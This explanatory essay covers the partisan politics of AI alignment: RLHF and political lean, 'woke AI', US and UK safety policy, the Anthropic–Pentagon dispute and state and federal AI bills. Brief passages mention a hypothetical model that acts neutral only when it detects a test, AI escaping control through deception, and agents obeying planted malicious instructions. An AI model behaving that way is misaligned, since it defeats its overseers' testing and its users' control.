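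### How human ratings can change a model's politics

The charge that alignment itself is left-wing usually concerns a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company starts with a model that has learned to continue text from the internet and other sources. It then shows people pairs of the model's answers and asks them to choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives each answer a score. The company then trains the original model to produce answers with higher scores.

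A small majority among raters can become a large majority among the model's answers. In a made-up example, a model has two possible answers to a question about the minimum wage. Answer A supports raising it, answer B opposes raising it, and before training the model gives each half the time. If 60% of raters prefer A, the standard reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.41/β), where β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behavior. If β is 0.2, the odds go from 1:1 to about 7.6:1, so the model gives A about 88% of the time.

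Real training does not reach this theoretical result exactly, and companies usually ask raters to judge helpfulness and accuracy, not to pick a side. If 60% of raters preferred a third answer that explained both positions, the same process would push the model toward balance. Ball and Hackemann point out in *Position* (2026) that a company can influence the outcome by choosing sympathetic raters and instructing them accordingly. It can also write down principles for the model to follow and use the model itself to judge its answers, which makes it even easier to change the model's values.

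Raters are only one possible source of a model's political lean. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of American social groups. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people than models without such training did. But *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024) reports that reward models trained to prefer true statements over false ones also came to favor left-leaning statements. That lean could come from the choice of facts in the training data, associations from earlier training, or a real correlation between the facts tested and left-wing positions.

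### Do the models lean left?

Most measurements find that AI models lean left. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) describes a consistent liberal orientation across most commercial models, whose causes remain unclear. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) cites a Stanford survey in which more than 10,000 Americans judged nearly all of 24 models to be left-leaning.

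Khetan and Khetan also tested eight models themselves, using 20 role-playing scenarios on subjects such as joining a union or caring for immigrants. Each scenario had four stages of increasing pressure to take a position. Three AI models scored the answers from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal. Seven models averaged between about +25 and +39. Musk's Grok averaged −8, but its answers varied so much that this could be chance.

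The zero on this scale may be in the wrong place. As a check, Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a balanced answer, and the judges scored it about 15 points to the left. Subtracting those 15 points reduces Claude's average lean from 25 to about 10 and Llama's from 39 to about 24, which is still well to the left. The judges were also the same kind of AI models as those being tested, and one of them, Claude, was itself tested.

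Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, makes a more basic criticism of the many studies that make a model agree or disagree with statements such as "The government should regulate corporations more". A model that would normally present both sides has to pick one, and its choice may reveal little about how it answers ordinary questions.

Tam compared a small Llama model from before and after alignment training, using 84 unfinished sentences. The earlier version completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the later one completed it with a neutral description. On abortion access, the earlier version produced an argument for it as a right, and the later one produced arguments for and against. Alignment training made the model's writing less partisan in both directions. The study also measured a pattern inside the model that distinguishes Republican from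 Democratic tweets, and training shrank the range of this measure from 1.75 to 0.40.

These results concern one small model from 2024, and its developer, Meta, used a simpler form of preference training without reinforcement learning. Tam also warns that the training suppresses partisan output without removing the partisan pattern inside the model, so a chatbot that inferred its user's party might produce partisan text again. Still, the study is good evidence against the claim that alignment training necessarily makes a model left-wing.

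Models that give balanced open-ended answers can still treat the two sides differently in subtler ways. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group that warns of catastrophic risks, gave models matched prompts on left- and right-coded topics and compared the tone of the answers and how much they helped each side. CAIS (2026) reports that none of the leading models it tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok and Claude, did well on both measures, and that a training method significantly reduced the bias. The group was therefore using alignment techniques to make models treat conservatives more fairly, even though conservatives might suspect it of wanting "woke" AI.

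### "Woke AI"

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and showed America's founders as people of color. Google had tried to make sure that requests such as "a picture of a doctor" would return people of various backgrounds, but it had not adequately allowed for requests where that made no sense. The company stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and apologized.

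Conservatives saw the pictures as evidence of a company inserting its politics into a product. The pictures were also a technical alignment failure, since Google did not intend to misrepresent history. Both descriptions can be true, because Google's aim reflected a contested view about representation and its system implemented that aim badly.

Musk had already made the complaint part of his business. He warned in 2022 that training AI to be "woke" would teach it to lie, and in 2023 his company xAI introduced Grok as a chatbot that would answer questions other systems refused. In 2025 he publicly promised to correct Grok's answers when he disagreed with them. Ball and Hackemann describe how the chatbot's tone soon changed, apparently because the company had edited its system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. After one such edit encouraged politically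 incorrect answers, Grok praised Hitler. Here too, one person's political aim led to behavior the company had not wanted.

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main threat to reliable AI and cites an episode like Gemini's as an example. Private users may still buy any model.

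To carry out the order, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in December 2025 to add the two principles to their contracts and update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Sellers had to supply documents on how their models work and what uses they permit, along with a way for users to report biased answers. The order lets companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing items such as system prompts and test results, without having to reveal a model's weights.

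Supporters can reasonably say that a government may specify what it buys. Critics object that an order that identifies one side's ideas as the threat is a strange way to require neutrality. Compliance is also hard to judge, since a model can look balanced in Tam's test and left-leaning in a forced-choice one. But the order does not reject alignment, since a company that wants to remove an ideological lean from its model has to use methods much like those that may have introduced it.

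### The censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann use this point to warn that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They distinguish three points at which a company, or a government that controls one, can intervene.

| Point of control | Cost | How lasting the change is | Political use |
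|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the text a model learns from | Very high | Fundamental | Chinese companies remove text containing banned political keywords |
| Training on preferences or written principles | Moderate to high | Persistent, but users can sometimes get around it | Chinese regulators require sets of questions a model must refuse |
| Hidden instructions and filters on answers | Low to moderate | Superficial and easy to reverse | xAI changed Grok's instructions |

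The clearest cases are in China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also cite the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity. The paper therefore gives liberals reasons for concern, as well as conservatives who remember Gemini.

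One objection is that governments can censor in other ways, such as by banning foreign models, as China already does. Another is that courts and constitutions protect speech in democracies. Ball and Hackemann reply that the American constitution restrains the government much more than it restrains companies, and may even protect a company that slants its own model. A libertarian might welcome "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions, as a guarantee of access to information, though they would also help someone who wanted to build a weapon.

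Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they think unaligned systems would cause serious harm. They recommend independent audits, competition between models, and better tests for censorship. Their argument gives people of any party a reason to ask who controls alignment methods, even if they support the research.

### Which goals divide voters?

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* used surveys in March 2024 to test its predictions about partisan reactions, described earlier. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate how important four goals were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). One goal, "safety", meant preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content. Another, the "aspirational" goal, was to encourage positive values and portray society as it ought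 to be.

The table shows the American results. The last two columns adjust for age, sex, education, AI use and views on free speech. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Goal | Average importance | Democrats compared with everyone else | Most conservative compared with most liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | +0.04 | −0.3* |
| Safety | 5.65 | +0.16 | −0.2 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | +0.05 | −0.7* |
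| Aspirational values | 4.55 | +0.26* | +0.1 |

Party made a clear difference only to ratings of the aspirational goal, and that difference was only about a quarter of a point. Ideology mattered most for ratings of reducing bias. Neither had a clear effect on ratings of safety, which women rated 0.69 points higher than men did. In Germany, Green Party supporters rated all four goals 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than others did, as the researchers had predicted.

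The columns understate the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Liberals are usually Democrats, so separating the effects of ideology and party makes each look smaller, and "everyone else" includes independents. The survey also predates the executive order on woke AI, and people who want a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may have no view on loss of control. Still, the results suggest that Americans disagree more about whether AI should promote fairness or an ideal society than about whether it should be accurate and safe.

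### Does the dispute reach the rest of alignment research?

Most of the partisan argument is about which values a model should express, whereas research on deception is about detecting when a model only appears to follow them. Suppose a company instructs a model to be strictly neutral, but the model complies only when it detects a test. A conservative who wants neutral answers and a progressive who wants fair ones would both need a way to discover this.

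Either side could also use interpretability. Tam used it to look for partisan patterns inside a model, and an official enforcing the woke AI order could use similar tools to check a seller's claims. The administration's AI Action Plan, released on the same day as the order, attacks ideological bias but supports interpretability research.

People disagree more about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop it. Andreessen thinks the idea confuses machines with living things, and some AI ethics researchers think it flatters the companies that build AI. These doubters come from both left and right, so the dispute is more about the evidence and whom to trust than about party politics.

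The dispute over values most affects research on making a model's refusals harder to get around. The same protection against jailbreaks that helps a company keep weapon instructions from terrorists also helps censors hide history from citizens. People who distrust whoever sets the rules therefore have a reason to oppose this research, even if they accept that AI is dangerous. Which party they belong to could depend on who is in power.

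## How did presidents change what the words "AI safety" signal?

In December 2020, near the end of his first term, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use AI that was "safe, secure, and resilient." Few people saw that wording as left-wing. By June 2025, his second administration had revoked Joe Biden's order on safe AI, his vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in front of world leaders, and his commerce secretary had removed "safety" from the name of a government institute. The institute kept testing AI models, though, so the change in wording is a poor guide to how the administration treated the work itself.

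### Biden's order

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which set out eight principles for federal policy. The first was that AI must be safe and secure. Its strictest rule applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden's three examples of such threats were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The last is a central subject of alignment research.

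Developers of these models had to share their safety test results with the government under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law (Defense One, 2024). The rule did not stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly on the tests.

Other principles had little to do with dangerous models. Biden endorsed collective bargaining for workers affected by AI and tied AI policy to his administration's work on racial equity. Even the order's definition of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, listed discriminatory outputs alongside unforeseen behavior. Because the order combined the concerns of AI safety and AI ethics, a Republican who disliked diversity programs could object to it without disagreeing with anything in it about deception or weapons.

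Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later, while visiting Britain for the first international summit on AI safety. She also argued for a broader meaning of "safety", saying that an old man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm faces a threat that is existential to him. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, had a narrower focus than her speech. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

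### The pledge, the revocation and the Paris speech

Trump came out against the order within weeks, telling a rally in Iowa that December that he would cancel it on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens," according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) put the pledge in its platform the following July. In the platform's two sentences on AI, the party accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. The two sentences did not mention catastrophic risk. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that AI was not yet among voters' main concerns, so few of them were likely to have been waiting for the pledge.

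Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, as he had promised. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) listed it 59th among the 78 executive actions being revoked. Trump gave diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" as his reasons and did not discuss AI.

Three days later he signed an order about AI itself (Federal Register, 2025). It called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. The word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of the order that Trump had revoked. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) criticized "unnecessary government control", and Fortune (2025) linked the new order to Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI". Trump told officials to review what agencies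 had done under Biden's order and change only what conflicted with the new policy, so testing could continue.

Vice President JD Vance went further than either order at an AI summit in Paris on February 11. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began, adding that he had come to talk about opportunity (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also referred derisively to Harris's speech at the earlier summit, according to Value the Markets' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*. His four priorities, quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), were American leadership in AI, light regulation, freedom from ideological bias and censorship, and growth that benefits workers.

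Vance's speech was a much clearer elite cue than Trump's orders, which had attacked a set of rules, because Vance attacked the phrase "AI safety" itself and tied it to a Democrat who had just lost a presidential election. Business groups understood it that way. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Vance also said that not all safety concerns should be dropped, but few people quoted that line.

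### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain's center-left Labour government was the first government to rename its AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, had founded the institute in 2023. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced on February 14, 2025, that it would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that its work "won't change" but that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He also told the committee's chair that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so the new name did not exclude the problem alignment researchers study.

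Kyle made the change three days after Vance's speech at the summit. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which 60 other countries signed, according to Fox News. Labour may have wanted to please the new American administration. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* presented the change as a sign that Britain, like the United States, would pursue growth with less regulation. Some critics were on the left, including the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, which objected to the British institute's closer ties with defense and national security. A center-left government dropped a word that a center-right one had chosen, so "safety" is not consistently a left-wing word.

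The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." In the same statement, he told the center to sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for dangerous capabilities. Officials named many of the same subjects in 2023 and 2025.

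| Subject | Biden's order | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named |
| AI escaping human control | Named | Named as a possible risk | Only covert behavior in foreign systems |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Excluded | Not named |
| Effects on workers | Named | Not named | Not named |

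The comparison is rough because Biden's order covered the whole federal government, while the other two columns each describe one office. But it suggests that both governments kept the dangers that worry their security services and dropped those from AI ethics. Loss of control, the subject closest to alignment research, fared worse in the US than in the UK.

*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the American change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. The center's early work partly supports both views. In September 2025 it reported that software agents built on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were far more likely than agents built on American models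 to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. An alignment researcher might also study whether a system can be hijacked that way, but the administration used the finding to warn people against a Chinese competitor.

### Sacks and the investors

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, made the administration's fullest case against the AI safety movement. Like Andreessen, he accused big companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit themselves. If a license to release a model cost $5 million in tests and lawyers, for example, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford it, but a startup with $10 million might have to give up. Vance made the same point in July 2024, saying that AI rules would make it "harder for new entrants" to innovate, as quoted by Improve the News.

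A rule can avoid some of this by exempting small developers. Biden's reporting requirement initially covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which almost no startup could afford in 2023. But the exemption will protect fewer small developers as computing gets cheaper, and a later administration could lower the threshold. The strength of the capture charge therefore depends on a proposal's details, and it is weaker against a reporting rule than against a license.

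Sacks also argued that events had refuted the "doomers", his term for people who expect an AI catastrophe. In August 2025 he pointed out that no company had raced far ahead of the others, though some doomers had predicted that one would. Several companies had models of similar ability, and he argued that competition would keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. This is a fair reply to the fear that one company will take over, but it doesn't address the fear that companies cannot control what they build. Competition could make losing control more likely if it pushes companies to cut testing short.

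American rules could also let China get ahead if they slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. Trump reduced the matter to "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*. The strength of this objection depends on how much delay a given rule causes. Two weeks of tests would matter little in a race that will last years, but a long pause could matter a lot. A country would also gain little by being first to build a system that it could not control.

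By September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies were themselves calling for a slower pace. Sacks, who had left his post, told them to slow down on their own. Basu reports that investors allied with Trump saw the warnings as a ploy to win favorable rules, and that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, agreed that the companies could slow down without Congress.

The usual reply is that if one of four leading developers pauses for six months, it loses customers and staff to the other three, and the public faces almost the same risk as before. A law that binds all four removes that disadvantage. Sacks still has a point about smaller precautions, such as longer testing, which a worried company could adopt without waiting for Congress.

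### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Trump used his harshest partisan language about an AI company during a contract dispute with Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

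On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism and declared it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.

Anthropic sued, and two courts issued differing preliminary rulings. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while the case against it continued. Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts.

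Only part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned alignment. Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons on their own, which is a claim about whether AI behaves as intended. Its objection to mass surveillance was about civil liberties and would apply even to a model that followed orders perfectly. The main disagreement was over who decides how the military uses a product it has bought, and someone can side with the Pentagon on that and still want more alignment research.

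Hours after Trump's announcement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. Critics doubted that the wording was as strict. If the limits were similar, the administration objected more to Anthropic, or to a supplier that argued about restrictions in public, than to the restrictions themselves. Either way, people who never read about the contract could hear the president call a company known for AI safety radical left.

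### Mythos, the accord and "Super Intelligence"

Less than six weeks later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger, and Bessent and Trump's chief of staff met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the White House. In May CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Trump's officials could call all of this cybersecurity, so they didn't need to rehabilitate the words "AI safety".

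Trump himself remained dismissive. Basu reports that in September he blamed the latest warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen." He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

On September 29, about two weeks later, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Biden had obtained voluntary promises, which also included outside testing, from seven companies in July 2023, before his executive order. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made both sets of promises. The two presidents ended up closer, at least on voluntary oversight, than their language suggests.

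The same day, Trump changed the vocabulary again with an order, separate from the accord, that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to older ones, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Trump explained the change by saying that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news," according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Hindustan Times reads the change as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

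According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the new term, "Super Intelligence", covers exactly what the law already calls artificial intelligence, at least until Trump's science adviser drafts a legal definition, which he had 60 days to do. A simple program that recommends films can therefore count as Super Intelligence. AI researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a system that would surpass people at almost every mental task, and many in the safety movement regard building one as the greatest danger.

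Politicians could now easily argue about superintelligence while meaning different things by it. MeriTalk reported in early November 2026 that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wanted to ban artificial superintelligence, while Trump said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)." Ansari meant a possible future technology, but Trump's term also covers the chatbots and data centers that exist now. A voter who knows only Trump's meaning could think Ansari wants to ban those too.

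### Did advocates turn Republicans against AI safety?

Some people in the field blame AI safety advocates for Republican hostility to the subject. They argue that AI safety was politically neutral until advocates took their proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them and so gave Republicans a reason to reject all of AI safety. This argument is right only if Republicans were open to AI safety beforehand, the advocates changed what Biden did, and the result turned Republicans against AI safety itself, not just against one executive order.

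The first condition is at least plausible. Trump's 2020 order and Sunak's institute show that leaders on the right could use the word "safety" without embarrassment. The second is harder to judge. The reporting rule and the definition of a dual-use model reflect advocates' concerns. But Biden's White House had already published a plan for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, mostly about discrimination and privacy, and Biden would probably have signed some order on AI without those advocates.

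The third condition fits the evidence worst. Trump first attacked Biden's order over censorship, and his party complained in its platform that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Neither criticism was about tests for weapons or deception. The parts of the order that best fit the label "Radical Leftwing" were on equity and labor, and they came from a different set of campaigners.

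Trump may have revoked Biden's AI order simply because new presidents undo their predecessors' work. *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), a later Trump order, counts 78 acts that he revoked on his first day, so the AI order does not seem to have been singled out. But he did not reverse everything automatically. Biden had signed an order to speed up the building of AI data centers only six days before the revocations, and Trump left it in place until July. He also sent his vice president abroad to ridicule the word "safety," which presidents do not usually do when they reverse a predecessor's policy.

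Trump's June 2024 fundraiser in San Francisco can't have caused his pledge, because he had made it in Iowa six months earlier. Tech Oversight's *Project 2025 and RNC platform* (2024), a briefing by a group that campaigns against big technology companies, quotes press reports that he raised money there from technology executives and venture capitalists. The Republican platform came out a month after the fundraiser. Technology investors probably had more influence on the later policy, which Sacks, who is one himself, helped write.

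Republicans had also long disliked regulation, and their 2024 platform promised to cut it in every industry. In R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, called the pledge an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI law by decree. This dislike of regulation explains better than the other accounts do why Trump's officials dropped a mandatory reporting rule but kept voluntary testing. It does not explain why they also disliked the word "safety".

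Critics of AI safety advocates are partly right that the advocates' work with the Biden administration helped make the term partisan. Vance would have had less reason to mock "safety" if it had not been the first principle of Biden's order and part of the name of Harris's institute. The parties tend to divide over almost any subject once a president takes a position on it, and advocates who helped a president do so were accepting that risk. But they had few alternatives in 2023, when Congress seemed unlikely to act, and nobody can know what would have happened to the term under a Republican president.

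Not everyone in the party shared the hostility. In September 2026 Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development." Trump's officials also rejected the label without rejecting the substance. In 2025 they renamed the Safety Institute and told it to keep testing models, even though they could have closed it and few voters would have noticed.

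## How do lawmakers divide over AI safety?

State legislators considered roughly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, before any president had given the two parties opposing positions on AI. In *How new issues become polarized*, the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff studied why some of these bills split Democrats from Republicans and others did not.

### What set off party fights in the states

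The researchers describe four triggers of partisanship: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy subsystem the bill enters. A policy subsystem is the set of committees, interest groups and familiar arguments around a subject such as policing or insurance. Because AI touches many subjects, supporters can often place a bill in the subsystem where they expect the least resistance, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping."

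Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment, software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, shows how a bill on algorithms can pass a legislature unanimously. The bill first required proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents doubted that the bias existed. The Republican sponsor then replaced that requirement with public access to the software's workings. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which made the bill look more like a dispute about how government uses technology than one about crime. Self-interest also helped, since the bail industry, which loses customers when courts release people without bail, took part in drafting the bill.

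In Colorado, how lawmakers divided seems to have depended most on who took part in the debate. A 2021 bill required insurers to test their pricing software for discrimination. Insurance associations took one side and civil rights and consumer groups took the other, no academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, legislators restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported that bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for it.

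Illinois legislators divided over how to regulate AI in hiring. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to review their video interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race to the state.

All of these bills became law, so the study cannot show how often partisanship stopped a bill from passing. The bills also dealt with AI ethics, mainly discrimination and privacy. Legislators already had party positions on racial bias but probably had none on an AI model that deceives its testers, so a bill about deception might be easier to keep nonpartisan.

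The researchers also emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129, about 2%, completed the survey, though they came from 44 states.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits for self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
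| Risks outweigh benefits for police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits for autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

About 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so the margin of error on a gap between the parties is roughly 18 points, even if the people who replied were typical of those who didn't. The gaps on regulation, policing and weapons are too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could explain the others. The researchers also found no clear party difference in support for funding AI research and development, the survey question closest to public funding of alignment research.

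Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found a similar pattern among elected officials in counties, cities and townships. They surveyed 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected much the same benefits and harms from AI, but Democrats more strongly supported a wide range of policies, including rules to ensure AI systems are safe, robust and fair.

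ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democratic officials and from 43% to 68% among Republican officials, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. Both surveys ended before Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, so most of these officials had not yet seen a president take a strong position on AI.

### Why 99 senators voted the same way

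The most lopsided vote on AI in Congress was about preempting state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. The Senate version, championed by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, would only have kept states that regulate AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the ban would undermine state laws protecting children and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the ban.

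Cruz himself voted for the amendment. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes him acknowledging that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." His reversal shows why the vote overstates agreement. Suppose 45 senators want the ban and 55 don't. The 45 will lose anyway, and each of them risks an attack ad accusing them of siding with technology companies against children. If 44 of them switch, the vote is 99 to 1, even though 45 senators still want the ban.

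Republicans also had a reason to drop the ban that was unrelated to AI. Removing it made some conservatives more comfortable voting for the rest of Trump's bill, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The senators who opposed the ban on its merits disagreed about what should replace it. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones, which left room to block them later. The state laws that she and Cantwell defended covered issues such as deepfakes, robocalls and children's safety, so the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on catastrophic risk.

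The House vote is also weak evidence of support for preemption, because representatives were voting on a huge budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it.

### A floor or a ceiling

A few months later, in November, Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) describes in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. After that attempt failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not repeal them himself.

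In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. One AI safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also wrote to oppose the block.

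Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, and would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules in these areas a minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

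Suppose federal law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while one state gives them three days and another gives them 30. A federal ceiling would replace both state rules, while a federal floor would replace only the 30-day rule, so companies would still have to meet the stricter three-day deadline.

The AI industry mainly wants a single national rule from Congress, and a floor does not provide one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and that she was considering going ahead without him. Her party had just won control of Congress and no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. A bill that began with sponsors from both parties could therefore end in a partisan vote, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger of AI.

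### State laws and their opponents

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, so the laws did not need Republican votes. Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote California's law, and Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's. But only one New York state senator voted against the bill in June 2025, so most Republican senators there evidently supported it.

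Some of the most effective opposition has come from Democrats. Wiener's first attempt, in 2024, would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it, and eight other California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to veto it, which he did. Elon Musk, who was then campaigning for Trump, supported the bill.

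Two years later Newsom told his officials to explore a "kill switch" requirement, and Khanna was cosponsoring a ban on superintelligence. Both are possible presidential candidates, so they may have been responding to their party's voters as much as to the evidence.

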